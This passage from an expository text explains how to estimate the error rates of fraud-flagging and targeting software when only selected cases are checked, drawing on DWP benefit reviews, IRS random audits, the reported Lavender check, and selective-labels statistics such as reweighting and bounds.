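A second AI model cannot replace the human check either, because two models that agree a claimant is honest may both have missed the same fraud. Dell and Rambachan cite a comparison of 349 models on one public leaderboard. When two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 42% of the time, compared with 13% expected by chance, and more accurate models tended to share more of their errors.

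### Random checks of benefits and taxes

DWP's yearly random review shows how much work a national estimate takes. For the year to March 2026, DWP reviewed 13,043 claims, about 0.05% of the claims in payment, across six benefits that make up 91% of benefit spending. Its staff draw the claims monthly, collect the information the department already holds, interview the claimant, usually by telephone, and compare the evidence with the award. Overall, DWP estimates that it overpaid 3.2% of benefit spending, or £9.9 billion, with fraud accounting for 2.2 percentage points.

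Some of these estimates rest on few cases. DWP reviewed 1,384 Personal Independence Payment claims and found overpayments in about 3 in 100, so its estimate of £660 million overpaid on that benefit is based on roughly 40 claims. Universal Credit had the largest sample, but DWP's estimate that official error caused £610 million of overpayments on that benefit still has an interval of £460 million to £790 million.

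The estimated overpayment rate for Universal Credit fell from 9.5% to 8.5% in a year, but DWP reports that the change was not statistically significant. The National Audit Office's *Report on Accounts* (2026), which uses the earlier, unrevised figure of 9.7%, describes the fall as "significant" in the everyday sense, not the statistical one. A minister could easily present a drop of that size as proof that a new fraud model works, even though it might be due to chance.

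In the 2026 exercise, DWP abandoned 2,315 of the sampled claims before they reached a reviewer, mostly because it had recently acted on the claim or planned to, or because payment had stopped. It replaced most of them from a reserve list. This is reasonable for a national estimate but could distort an evaluation of a flagging model. If a flag triggers a review and a recent review removes the claim from the sample, the sample will contain too few flagged claims. An evaluator should keep those claims and use the result of the earlier review if it was thorough enough.

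A yearly sample like this could also measure a model's recall fairly cheaply if DWP recorded whether the model had flagged each sampled claim. But DWP's review leaves out Universal Credit advances, which its best-known model screens. DWP estimates fraud and error on those advances at between £20 million and £90 million a year, too wide a range to show how much the model misses.

Random selection also does not settle who is responsible for an error. When claimants fail to declare income from another benefit, DWP sometimes records a claimant error even though its own records show the payment. The National Audit Office has argued since 2018-19 that these are official errors. DWP estimates that it overpaid £62 million in 2025-26 by failing to take other benefits into account.

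The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) audits most returns because something about them suggests an error. It also audits some at random, through its National Research Program, to learn about returns that its usual rules would pass over. In *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits*, Elzayn, Smith and colleagues (2025) used these random audits to study whom the IRS selects. They found that it audits Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of other taxpayers, although its selection process does not use race. They give a range because neither they nor the IRS know each taxpayer's race.

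The IRS audits Black people who claim the earned income tax credit, a payment for low-paid workers, more often than other claimants. This difference accounts for more than three quarters of the gap, according to the Star Tribune's *Black Americans are much more likely to face tax audits, study finds*, which reports on an earlier version of the study. Elzayn and colleagues trace the difference largely to a policy of looking for wrongly claimed refundable credits, which the government pays even to people who owe no tax.

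Selecting returns by total underreported tax instead, while auditing the same number of credit claimants, would lower the share of audited taxpayers who are Black. It would also uncover more unpaid tax, but each audit would cost more on average because more audits would involve business income. Ordinary audits alone could not support this comparison, because they find errors only in the returns that the existing rules select.

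### The reported check of Lavender

The best-known account of a random check in war concerns the Israeli system Lavender. +972 Magazine's *‘Lavender’* (2024), an investigation with the Hebrew-language outlet Local Call, relies on six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. They said that Lavender learned the characteristics of known members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad, then rated almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to be a militant. People above a chosen rating became potential targets. At its peak, the list of potential targets reportedly contained 37,000 people, most of them supposedly junior militants.

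According to the officers, the army at first used the lists only as an auxiliary tool. About two weeks into the war that began in October 2023, intelligence staff manually checked a random sample of several hundred people Lavender had marked. They concluded that it was right about a person's affiliation with Hamas 90% of the time, and the army then approved sweeping use of the lists. Officers no longer had to examine the raw intelligence or ask why the software had marked someone.

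One officer described spending about 20 seconds confirming that each target was a man, since the armed groups have no women in their military wings. This check could catch a woman marked by mistake, but it couldn't identify a man wrongly marked. Another officer said about the lists that even if you aren't certain about one person, "you know that statistically it's fine".

Two of the officers said the army allowed strikes expected to kill up to 15 or 20 civilians for each junior militant. The army often bombed people at home with their families, so a wrong flag could lead to the deaths of many more people than the one Lavender had marked.

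The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) reject this account. *The IDF's Use of Data Technologies in Intelligence Processing* (IDF, 2024; last updated October 2026) calls it "completely false" that Lavender autonomously selects targets or that Israel uses it to strike unlawfully. It describes Lavender as a database that cross-references existing intelligence, not a list of people approved for attack. Under the IDF's rules, an analyst must identify each target, an authorised intelligence officer must approve it, and a commander decides whether to strike after assessing the expected harm to civilians. If officers followed those rules, a wrong entry in Lavender was only a bad lead, and the 90% figure does not describe the accuracy of strikes. The document gives no error rate for the database or for approved targets.

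Outsiders have little evidence to settle the matter. Ynetnews also reported the 90% figure, but took it from the Guardian, whose report relied on the same officers. Elliott, in *Expedient or Reckless?*, suggests that the IDF describes how the process was designed to work, while the officers describe how people used it under pressure. As evidence of haste, Elliott cites Israeli announcements of 3,600 targets in the first 100 hours of bombing, or 36 an hour, but this was before Lavender's lists were reportedly approved, so the figure cannot show how officers used them. A former military lawyer who replied to Elliott warned against trusting unnamed sources. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, a commentary from the London defence institute RUSI, concludes that nobody can fully judge the claims unless the IDF gives access to its systems.

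If the check took place as the officers described, it had bigger weaknesses than its size. For example, if staff checked 300 people and judged 270 of them correctly marked, the 95% interval for precision would be about 86% to 93%, so 7% to 14% of the people marked would be wrongly marked. On a list of 37,000 with the same error rate, that would be about 2,600 to 5,200 people.

The check could not measure how many militants Lavender missed, because staff reportedly sampled only people it had marked. It also could not measure the accuracy of the strikes, because an officer might bomb a house that a correctly marked fighter had already left. Three officers described such a strike in the later part of the investigation, which Green Social Thought republished. They also said that after strikes on junior targets, the army stopped checking whether the target had died, so it lost a chance to find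 errors that the sample had missed.

The meaning of "correct" is also unclear. +972 Magazine describes the sample as a test of affiliation with Hamas, but elsewhere treats the remaining 10% as people outside Hamas's military wing. Affiliation is a broader category, because Hamas also ran a government with police and civil defence workers. One source said the training data included civil defence workers labelled as Hamas operatives. If the reviewers used an equally loose definition, they would have counted some civilians as correct flags.

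Reviewers may also have repeated the software's mistakes. An officer said that most of Lavender's errors arose when a militant had given a phone to a relative or someone else. A reviewer who relied on the same phone records could easily have attributed the phone to the same wrong person.

Finally, the list reportedly changed after the check. The same officer said that on days without enough targets the army attacked people with lower ratings, and that a broader definition of an operative at times added police and civil defence workers. Suppose the army drew the sample from a list of 20,000 people, 90% of them correctly marked, and then lowered the threshold to add 17,000 more, only 60% of them correctly marked. Precision would fall from 90% to 76% on the full list. The army would have needed to check a new random sample after each change of threshold or definition, ideally with separate results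 for the newly added people.

### Objections to random checks

Institutions often object to the cost, especially of investigating people who show no sign of guilt. DWP gives cost as its reason for not reviewing some small benefits, which is defensible when little money is at stake. But the objection is weaker when an institution already investigates every flagged case. The invented agency could take its 400 flagged cases from investigations it would carry out anyway, so only the 1,000 unflagged cases would add work, increasing its investigations by a fifth.

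In war, time is usually what limits checking. One officer who defended Lavender told +972 Magazine that verifying junior militants was not worth the manpower. By the officers' account, though, the army found time to check several hundred people two weeks into the war, and 300 checks would cover less than 1% of a list of 37,000. Wolf notes that the law requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify a target, which allows them to weigh the military disadvantages of a precaution against the civilian lives it would save. A sample can help with that judgement by showing how many errors to expect without further checks. It can't replace verifying each target, because knowing that a list is 90% correct doesn't identify the people wrongly included.

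Secrecy is a better reason to withhold the files than to refuse the check, because an army could let cleared staff from outside the targeting unit review the cases. It could then publish only the number of cases sampled, how many were wrong, how many could not be settled, and the definition of an error. Even those figures might show an enemy, for example, that the software performs badly in a particular area, so the army might have to delay or combine some results.

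The ethical objection is harder to answer. DWP's reviewers ask people on means-tested benefits for bank statements from all their accounts, and the department can end the claims of those who don't provide them. Most of the people it selects at random have done nothing wrong. DWP exempts terminally ill claimants, and an agency could reduce the harm further by using records it already holds where possible, paying people for their time and not stopping a benefit just because someone doesn't reply. But gentler checks will miss some fraud, and if the agency uses them only for unflagged claimants, it will underestimate how much the software misses.

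In a war zone, random checks of unmarked people could put thousands of civilians under closer surveillance. An army can avoid much of this by sampling only the people its software has marked and using intelligence it already holds, but it will then learn nothing about the lawful targets the software failed to mark. That may be acceptable if the main concern is killing the wrong people, because the most important measure is then the share of marked people who are not lawful targets. Choosing people at random for a strike would be unethical, and it is unnecessary because an army can investigate whether someone is a fighter before any attack.

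## Estimating errors when only selected cases were followed up

Often the evaluator has no random sample, only the cases that staff chose to follow up. Suppose caseworkers at the invented agency investigate 3,000 of the 5,000 flags and find 900 frauds, a hit rate of 30%. The 2,000 flags they skip contain another 100 frauds, so the software's true precision is 20%. The hit rate is higher because the caseworkers picked the more suspicious claims, as they should, and an evaluator who used it as an estimate of precision would overstate the precision by half.

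In *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017), Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues set the problem out formally for judges who decide whether to release defendants before trial. Every case has recorded features X, a decision D and an outcome Y. D is 1 if the decision lets someone see the outcome, as when a judge releases a defendant or a caseworker investigates a flag, and 0 if it does not. The file holds X and D for every case, but Y only where D = 1. For the agency's flags:

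P(Y = 1) = P(D = 1) × P(Y = 1 | D = 1) + P(D = 0) × P(Y = 1 | D = 0)

0.20 = 0.60 × 0.30 + 0.40 × 0.05

The agency knows every number on the right except the last, the 5% fraud rate among the flags it skipped. An evaluator can estimate that rate, or avoid needing it, by making an assumption about how staff chose which flags to investigate. Worst-case limits don't require such an assumption, but they can be wide. All the calculations here assume the investigators' verdicts are correct.

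Medical researchers have long called this problem verification bias. Doctors order an invasive test mainly for patients who already seem ill, so researchers who judge a cheaper test only on those patients get a misleading measure of its accuracy. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (Schubert, Håkansson and Obermeyer, 2026) cites a 1983 paper by Begg and Greenes, whose correction is still the usual starting point. The correction estimates the disease rate separately for each result of the cheaper test, and for each recorded symptom if symptoms also influenced the doctors' decision to order the invasive test. It then applies that rate to everyone with the same result and symptoms, including those who never had the invasive test.

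### Reweighting and doubly robust estimates

The same correction works for the agency if its caseworkers chose which claims to follow up based on something in the file. For example, they might have concentrated on claims that disagreed with the employer's wage records and otherwise chosen at random.

| | Flags | Investigated | Frauds found | Hit rate | Estimated frauds among all flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
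| Wage records disagree | 2,000 | 1,920 | 864 | 45% | 900 |
| Wage records agree | 3,000 | 1,080 | 36 | 3.3% | 100 |
| Total | 5,000 | 3,000 | 900 | 30% | 1,000 |

Reweighting reaches the same answer case by case. If e(X) is the chance that staff investigate a flag with features X, each investigated flag stands in for 1/e(X) flags:

estimate = (1/N) Σ DᵢYᵢ / e(Xᵢ)

Here e is 0.96 where the wage records disagree and 0.36 where they agree, so the estimate is (864 / 0.96 + 36 / 0.36) / 5,000 = 20%. A real file may have hundreds of features, and the evaluator then has to fit a statistical model for e(X). Any mistake in that model carries over into the estimate.

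A doubly robust estimate guards against this with a second model, m(X), which predicts the fraud rate from the features:

estimate = (1/N) Σ [ m(Xᵢ) + Dᵢ(Yᵢ − m(Xᵢ)) / e(Xᵢ) ]

The estimate is correct if either of the two models is right. Suppose e is right but m is useless and predicts 30% for every flag. Where the wage records disagree, investigators found 288 more frauds than m predicted, which becomes 300 after weighting. Where the records agree, they found 288 fewer, which becomes 800 after weighting. The net correction is −500 frauds in 5,000 flags, or −10 points, which brings the estimate back to 20%. If m is right and e is wrong, predicted and actual frauds match in each group, so the wrong weights multiply differences of zero. The formula resembles the one for correcting a language model's labels with a random sample, but here the weights have to correct for a sample that wasn't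 random.

An agency may also want to know how its software will do in a place where nobody has investigated anything yet. Ulichney and Coston (2026), in *Beyond the Training Distribution*, multiply the weight for selection by a second weight for the change of population:

expected error in the new place = average over the old place of [p_new(X) / p_old(X)] × [D / e(X)] × error

If a second town had 3,000 flags with disagreeing wage records and 2,000 without, and each group had the same fraud rate as in the first town, precision there would be about 28%. Ulichney and Coston tested a doubly robust version of this method on records from American intensive-care units, using real patients but simulated outcomes so they knew the true answer. It had the smallest bias of the methods tested at the three hospitals whose patients differed from those at the original one. Methods that corrected only for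 the selection, or only for the change of hospital, could give estimates far from the true value.

### When staff act on facts outside the data

Reweighting assumes that, among cases with the same recorded features, the ones staff investigated are no more likely to be fraudulent than the ones they skipped. If the agency's caseworkers instead ignored the wage records and chose which flags to investigate by how the claimant sounded on the phone, without recording their impressions, investigated and skipped flags would look alike in the file. Every weight would then be 5,000 / 3,000, and the evaluator would estimate 1,500 frauds and a precision of 30%, the same precision as without reweighting.

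The agency cannot test this assumption directly from the file, and a doubly robust formula offers no protection if the assumption is false. In simulations where selection depended on a variable missing from the data, every method Ulichney and Coston tried became more biased as the dependence grew. If the agency can still investigate the skipped claims, it should investigate 200 of them at random. It would expect to find about 10 frauds, which would put the precision between about 19% and 22% without any assumption about how the caseworkers chose which claims to investigate.

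Unrecorded facts can even reverse a model's ranking of patients. Schubert and colleagues trained three models to predict from electrocardiograms (ECGs) which patients would need a narrowed heart artery widened or bypassed. Doctors had sent all the training patients for cardiac catheterisation, an invasive test. The researchers measured performance by AUC, the chance that a model scores a random patient with the outcome above a random patient without it; guessing gives 0.5. Among catheterised patients, the models' AUC was 0.74 to 0.77. Among the far larger group whose doctors had ordered neither catheterisation nor a stress test, the models' AUC for major heart trouble within 30 days was 0.38 to 0.48, worse than guessing.

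Some heart disease does not show on an ECG. Doctors tend to send a patient with a normal ECG for catheterisation only if something else worries them, such as the symptoms or a blood test, and such patients are often ill. A model trained on catheterised patients therefore learns to associate some normal-looking ECGs with disease, but this association does not hold for patients whom doctors saw no reason to test.

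The two sets of figures measure different outcomes, because nobody knows which untested patients had a narrowed artery. That might explain some of the drop, but not all. Models trained on types of heart attack that tend to show on an ECG scored 0.68 to 0.71 on the same untested patients, while one trained on unstable angina, which often doesn't show, scored 0.31. In a simulation of the mechanism, reweighting by the model's own input left the AUC unchanged at 0.38, but weights that also used the doctors' hidden information raised it to 0.64. An evaluator with data on only the tested patients would not have detected the problem.

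Scrutinising one group more closely tends to uncover more wrongdoing in it, but can also lower that group's risk scores. Rambachan and Roth (2020), in *Bias In, Bias Out*, consider police who search people partly because of behaviour that is never recorded. The people they search are riskier than their records suggest, so a model trained on searches overestimates the risk of everyone else. If officers are prejudiced against Black people and search them on weaker grounds, the Black people they search are closer to a cross-section of all Black people. The model then gives Black people lower risk scores than it would have if the officers had been fair.

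Counting everyone the police did not search as innocent reverses this effect. Suppose 10% of people in each of two groups carry contraband, and police search half of one group and a tenth of the other, choosing at random within each. This rule would give carrying rates of 5% and 1%. At the invented agency, it would give a precision of 18%, which is close to the truth only because the caseworkers are good at choosing which cases to skip.

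### Contraction and other comparisons

Lakkaraju and colleagues proposed a method called contraction, which tests whether software would do better than people at the same level of strictness. It does not require a model of how staff make decisions. It could be used, for example, in a court that assigns defendants to judges at random.

1. Find the most lenient judge, whose decisions leave the most outcomes visible. Say this judge releases 900 defendants, of whom 180 miss their court date.
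2. Rank those 900 by the software's risk score and remove the riskiest until as many remain as a stricter judge released. If the stricter judge released 700, remove 200.
3. Count the failures among those who remain. If 80 of the 200 missed court, 100 failures are left, or 10% of the original 1,000 defendants.
4. Compare this with the stricter judge's own record. If 130 of that judge's 700 released defendants missed court, the failure rate is 13%, and the software would have done better at equal strictness.

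The lenient judge released all 200 people whom the software would have detained, so every outcome in the calculation is on record. Of those 200 people, 120 came to court, so 60% of the extra detentions would have been unnecessary.

If defendants were not randomly assigned to judges, the stricter judge may have had riskier defendants. The method also needs one judge to be very lenient, because it can simulate policies stricter than that judge's but not more lenient ones. The 100 people whom the lenient judge detained are always treated as detained, even if the software would have released some of them. The software's result is based on one judge's defendants, so it will be imprecise if that judge heard few cases.

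A caseworker who investigates nearly everything is the agency's counterpart of a lenient judge. If such a caseworker received 500 flags at random, investigated 475 and found 98 frauds, the precision on all 500 would be between 19.6% and 24.6%, however many of the other 25 were frauds. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) proves that, for cases of a given kind, the most lenient decision-maker provides the tightest lower limit on the outcome.

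An evaluator can sometimes show that a better system exists without knowing how often the current one errs. Liu, Molinari and Velez (2026), in *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels*, study the frontier between accuracy and fairness. An algorithm is on this frontier if no alternative improves its accuracy for either of two groups, or its fairness, without worsening another of the three. For one common pair of measures, the share of wrong classifications and the gap between the groups' flag rates, they can check whether any possible values of the missing outcomes would put the algorithm in use on the frontier. If none would, they construct a single replacement that is more accurate for both groups and no less fair, whatever the missing outcomes are.

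This part of their method assumes nothing about how staff selected cases. If selection depended only on recorded features, they can also estimate the frontier itself and put a confidence set around it. They are still developing the software and the applications to real data, so nobody yet knows how often the stronger result will be available in practice.

### Officials assigned at random

If an agency assigns cases to officials at random, which official receives a case affects the chance that anyone learns the outcome but is unrelated to the outcome itself. Economists call such a source of variation an instrument. Suppose five caseworkers each receive 1,000 of the agency's flagged cases at random.

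| Share of flags investigated | Frauds found | Hit rate |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 160 | 40.0% |
| 50% | 173 | 34.6% |
| 60% | 183 | 30.5% |
| 70% | 190 | 27.1% |
| 80% | 194 | 24.3% |

The hit rate falls as caseworkers go further down their piles, and it would equal the precision if they investigated every flag. Since none of them do, the evaluator has to extend the trend. A straight line through all five hit rates reaches about 16%, and a line through the last two reaches about 18%. Extending the number of frauds found by the last two caseworkers gives 202 per 1,000 flags, or 20%. The 20% estimate happens to be right, but an evaluator would have no sure way of knowing that. The estimates are also subject to chance. With only 1,000 flags per caseworker, the 18% estimate has a margin of error of about 11 percentage points either way.

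Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2024), in *Building Non-Discriminatory Algorithms in Selected Data*, applied this approach to New York City bail cases from 2008 to 2013. They imagined a "supremely lenient" judge who releases almost everyone, so that the misconduct rate among this judge's released defendants would be close to the rate for all defendants. New York had no such judge, so they fit a flexible trend to the judges with high release rates and extrapolated from it. Some of these judges released 85% or more of defendants, so they had less far to extrapolate than in the agency's table.

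Judges released 72% of defendants, and 30% of those released later missed court or were arrested again. A conventional risk score, trained only on released defendants, rated Black defendants 2.5 percentage points higher than white defendants with the same potential for misconduct. Correcting for selection reduced the score's mean squared error by about 12.5% but hardly changed the racial gap. Arnold and colleagues removed the gap by adjusting the score's inputs. The estimated gain in accuracy depends on the same extrapolation as the correction, because nobody observed what the detained defendants would have done if released.

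An earlier bail study, *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* by Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018), used near-random assignment to compare an algorithm with judges. According to Arnold and colleagues, it showed that algorithms could be more accurate than the judges and also reduce racial disparities. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* by Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) used related tools and found that 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it. An institution that cites human review as its safeguard would need to test its own reviewers in a similar way, because they may perform differently from the judges.

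The approach also requires that officials affect the recorded outcome only by deciding whether it becomes visible. Bail decisions come fairly close to meeting this requirement, although a judge who explains the court date more clearly might get more defendants to turn up. A benefits agency is further from meeting it, because the same caseworker chooses which flags to follow up and investigates them. A high hit rate could then mean that the caseworker chose carefully, was better at finding fraud, or was too quick to allege it. The agency could avoid this problem by having one person choose the flags and giving the investigation to someone who doesn't know who chose them.

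Assignment is also often less random than it looks. Call workers on night or weekend shifts may handle very different cases from their colleagues, as De-Arteaga, Jeanselme and colleagues (2021) note in *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support*. Arnold and colleagues dealt with this by adjusting for the court and time of each hearing.

### Labels from expert agreement

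Reweighting fails if staff never investigate some kinds of case, since e(X) is then zero and no investigated case can represent the others. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, argue that such gaps are to be expected, because experts who feel sure of the outcome make the decision that leaves it unobserved. They propose trusting the experts' judgement on cases where the experts agree. The evaluator fits a model of the staff's decisions, finds the cases with, say, less than a 5% chance of investigation, and fills in the outcome that the staff evidently expected. The evaluator can then use reweighting for the remaining cases.

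They tried this on reports to a child-maltreatment hotline in Allegheny County, with data on 47,305 children. Call workers decide which reports to investigate, and the data record whether a child went into care only for investigated reports. The added labels made little difference to measured performance, because the model confidently predicted few of the workers' decisions to drop a report. The researchers then altered the data so that workers confidently and correctly dropped many more reports. A model trained only on investigated reports did badly on the dropped ones, and this could not be detected from its score on the investigated reports.

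Experts can agree for reasons unrelated to the outcome they expect. One example in the 2018 paper is defendants who are ineligible for bail, as people arrested for murder in New Hampshire may be. All judges detain these defendants because the law requires it, even if they expect the defendants to come to court.

The greater danger is that experts share the same error. In their later paper, De-Arteaga and colleagues extend the method to data in which only one expert saw each case. They check whether a predicted decision draws on the past decisions of many experts or only a few. They acknowledge that consistent experts may share a mistaken belief or a prejudice, and that the observed data alone cannot rule this out. They suggest comparing demographic groups, which can raise a suspicion of bias but cannot establish whether it exists.

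Suppose the invented agency's caseworkers never investigate people who run cash businesses, because fraud there is hard to prove. Labelling by agreement would label all these claimants honest. Software that had learned to ignore cash businesses would get a perfect score on them, and an evaluator would count every correct flag from better software as a false positive. Before accepting such labels, an evaluator should find out why staff agree and have someone investigate at least a few of the cases that staff always drop.

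### Strikes and secret watchlists

Bail suits these methods unusually well because courts record whether released defendants appear. In targeting, neither striking nor holding fire reliably reveals the truth about the target, because a strike may destroy the evidence and there may be no further investigation if the commander holds fire. A security service may learn a good deal about the people on its watchlist but much less about those it considered and left off. Being watched may also change how people behave, so even a visible outcome can be hard to interpret.

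Armies and security services also have good reasons not to assign cases at random, since they may want an analyst who knows the area, the language or the armed group. An analyst who rejects many targets may then have poor leads, and comparing that analyst with a colleague elsewhere would reveal little about the software. Contraction would require an analyst who follows up nearly every flag thoroughly. If the officers' account of Lavender is right, such an analyst would have been hard to find in a unit where an officer spent about 20 seconds on each target.

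Reweighting needs a record of every flag, including those that staff rejected, and of what staff knew when they decided. An analyst may act on an informant's remark, or on a report from another agency that cannot go into the targeting database. Hidden information of this kind reversed the ECG models' rankings. Using expert agreement instead is no safer, because analysts who rely on the same phone records can all make the same mistake.

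An institution could make later evaluation easier by logging each rejected flag and the reason for rejecting it, and by assigning comparable files to qualified analysts at random. Neither step requires it to monitor anyone new or publish anything. Random assignment could make the work slower and less accurate if it took files away from the analysts who knew them best, so it suits new files better than ones already under investigation.

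## Setting upper and lower limits on an error rate

Reweighting, extrapolating from lenient officials and trusting expert agreement all need an assumption about the cases nobody followed up. An evaluator who cannot defend any such assumption can still work out the lowest and highest error rates that fit the data, which statisticians call bounds. The evaluator can then add assumptions one at a time and report how much each narrows the range.

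### The widest range

The invented agency's caseworkers investigated 3,000 of its 5,000 flags and found 900 frauds. If none of the 2,000 skipped flags is fraud, precision is 900 / 5,000, or 18%. If all of them are, it is 2,900 / 5,000, or 58%. Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, gives the general formula, first published in 1989. With Y = 1 for fraud and D = 1 for an investigated flag, it is:

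P(Y = 1 | D = 1) × P(D = 1) ≤ P(Y = 1) ≤ P(Y = 1 | D = 1) × P(D = 1) + P(D = 0)

For the agency, the lower limit is 0.30 × 0.60 = 0.18, and the upper limit is 0.18 + 0.40 = 0.58. The width of the range always equals the share of missing outcomes, here 40%. Flags that reviewers examine but cannot settle also count as missing.

The same reasoning gives only very wide limits on recall. If nobody has investigated the 95,000 unflagged claims, anywhere from none to all of them could be fraudulent, so recall could be between 0.9% and 100%. The random check of 1,000 unflagged claims put the number of missed frauds between about 520 and 1,860, which narrows the range for recall to between 33% and 85%.

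### Missing outcomes and sampling error

The limits of 18% and 58% describe all of the agency's flags, so they have no sampling error. Suppose the evaluator had instead drawn 500 flags at random and found that caseworkers had investigated 300 of them and confirmed 90 frauds. The limits would be the same, but each would have a margin of error. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) uses a standard 95% interval for such cases, which subtracts 1.645 standard errors from the lower limit and adds 1.645 to the upper one. The multiplier is smaller than the usual 1.96 because the true rate cannot be close to both ends of a wide range at once. For these 500 flags, the interval is about 15% to 62%.

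With 50,000 flags, the range would be 17.7% to 58.4%. Adding more flags would never narrow it beyond 18% to 58%, because caseworkers would have skipped 40% of the new flags too. To narrow it further, the agency has to investigate some of the flags it skipped. Investigating 1,000 of them, however it chose them, would shrink the range by 20 points. The random check of 200 skipped flags suggested earlier would narrow it far more, because a random sample also provides evidence about the flags that remain unchecked.

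### Adding one assumption at a time

Caseworkers try to pick the more suspicious flags, so the evaluator may be willing to assume that skipped flags are no more likely to be fraudulent than investigated ones. This monotonicity assumption gives the direction of a difference but not its size. Under it, the fraud rate among skipped flags is at most 30%, so precision is at most 0.18 + 0.40 × 0.30 = 30%.

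| Assumption about the skipped flags | Their fraud rate | Precision of all flags |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% to 100% | 18% to 58% |
| At most twice as likely to be fraud as investigated flags | 0% to 60% | 18% to 42% |
| No likelier to be fraud | 0% to 30% | 18% to 30% |
| At most half as likely | 0% to 15% | 18% to 24% |
| Exactly as likely | 30% | 30% |

An evaluator who reports the hit rate as the precision is making the last assumption in the table. Only that assumption produces a single number, which is wrong because the true precision is 20%. Manski calls this trade-off the Law of Decreasing Credibility, under which stronger assumptions make a conclusion less credible.

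Even a monotonicity assumption can fail. If caseworkers skip cash businesses because fraud there is hard to prove, fraud could be more common among the skipped flags than among the ones they investigate. The direction of the assumption also depends on how cases are selected for review. People who appeal have probably been wrongly flagged more often than people who don't, so the cases nobody appeals should have a lower error rate.

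In *Estimating the COVID-19 Infection Rate*, Manski and Molinari (2020) made an assumption of this kind. By 6 April 2020 Italy had tested only about 1.2% of its population, so without any assumption about the untested, the range for the infection rate would have been almost 99 percentage points wide. Health services mostly tested people who had symptoms or had been near someone infected. Manski and Molinari therefore assumed that untested people were no more likely to have been infected than tested people, and allowed for 10% to 40% of negative tests being wrong. Their range for Italy was 0.3% to 51%.

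### Limiting how far unseen cases may differ

Rambachan, Coston and Kennedy (2022), in *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding*, offer a middle way between assuming nothing about the unseen cases and assuming that they are just like the seen ones. In one version of their method, the evaluator chooses two numbers, Γ_low and Γ_high, and assumes that for cases with the same recorded features X:

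Γ_low × (rate among seen cases) ≤ rate among unseen cases ≤ Γ_high × (rate among seen cases)

Setting both numbers to 1 is the same as making the assumption behind reweighting. Such numbers are called sensitivity parameters because changing them shows how sensitive the result is to that assumption.

Recorded features can make the range much narrower. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that caseworkers concentrated on claims that disagreed with the wage records. They skipped only 80 of those flags, and 45% of the ones they investigated were fraud. They skipped 1,920 of the other flags, and 3.3% of the ones they investigated were fraud. If skipped flags are at most twice as likely to be fraud as investigated ones in the same group, they contain at most 72 + 128 = 200 frauds. Precision is then between 18% and 22%. Without the wage records, the same factor of two gave an upper limit of 42%.

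The evaluator still has to justify the factor. One way is to use a proxy, an outcome that is known for everyone and related to the missing one. For example, a bank might know whether an applicant it refused later defaulted on a credit card. The evaluator then assumes the proxy matches the true outcome as often among unseen cases as among seen ones.

Randomly assigning cases to officials can also narrow the limits, because each official's cases give a separate range and the true rate must lie in all of them. At the agency, the caseworker who investigated 80% of 1,000 flags found 194 frauds, so precision is between 19.4% and 39.4%, give or take sampling error. The lower limit is high enough to reject the 16% estimate, which came from extending a straight line through all five caseworkers' hit rates.

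A small pilot would give more direct evidence. Caseworkers could mark which of 300 new flags they would normally skip, and then investigate all 300. If the flags they would have skipped turned out to be fraudulent a fifth as often as the rest, it would be easy to defend an upper limit of half as often for similar flags. The evaluator should choose a main value for the limit before seeing the final result, and also publish the results for several other values.

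Rambachan and colleagues tried their method on 372,346 applications for personal loans at the Commonwealth Bank of Australia. About a third had led to a loan. In the other cases the bank had refused or the applicant had turned down the offer, so nobody knew whether the applicant would have defaulted. The researchers built a credit score from funded loans and measured its mean squared error, the average squared gap between the predicted probability of default and what happened (1 for default, 0 otherwise). On funded loans the error was 0.143. They assumed that unfunded applicants were at least as likely to default as similar funded ones, and at most twice as likely. Under this assumption, the error across all applications was between 0.138 and 0.182.

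On funded loans, the error was 0.169 for applicants with below-median incomes and 0.136 for the rest. These figures are a poor guide to how well credit scores can work, because only 2% of funded loans defaulted within the five months studied, and a score that gave everyone a 2% risk would have had an error of about 0.02. They do show how to test a conclusion against missing outcomes. The ranges for the two groups began to overlap only when Rambachan and colleagues let unfunded applicants be 1.69 times as likely to default as similar funded ones (Γ = 1.69). This is a breakdown value, the point at which the data no longer support the conclusion that the error is higher for lower-income applicants. It is useful because readers who disagree about the right value of Γ can each judge whether 1.69 is plausible.

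The lower limit in this application is easier to dispute. An applicant who turned the bank down for a cheaper loan elsewhere may well have been a safer borrower than one who accepted, but Γ_low = 1 assumes that, among applicants with the same features, those who declined were on average no safer than those who accepted. The income gap also depends on which measure is used, since the score's AUC was about the same for both income groups even on funded loans.

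### Comparing two systems

An institution may be able to tell whether a new system is better than its current practice even if both error rates are very uncertain. Suppose a new ranking, like the caseworkers, would choose 3,000 of the agency's 5,000 flags for investigation, including 2,700 that the caseworkers chose. It drops 300 flags that they investigated, of which 15 were fraud, and adds 300 that they skipped. Investigating a fraud or skipping an honest claim counts as a correct choice.

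| | Lowest share correct | Highest share correct |
|---|---|---|
| Caseworkers | 18% | 58% |
| New ranking | 23.4% | 63.4% |
| Difference, from subtracting the two ranges | −34.6 points | +45.4 points |
| Difference, calculated directly | −0.6 points | +11.4 points |

Subtracting the ranges is too pessimistic because it pairs the worst case for one system with the best case for the other, although both face the same claims. Both systems skip the same 1,700 flags, so whatever those contain affects both scores equally. The comparison depends only on the 300 added flags, and the new ranking is better if more than 15 of them are fraud. The agency can find out which ranking is better by investigating only those 300.

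*Predictive Performance Comparison of Decision Policies Under Confounding* (Guerdan, Coston and colleagues, 2024) proves that calculating the difference between two systems directly gives a narrower range for accuracy, recall and the false-positive rate, among other measures, whenever the outcomes of cases that neither system selects are uncertain. Precision is the exception because it depends only on the cases a system selects.

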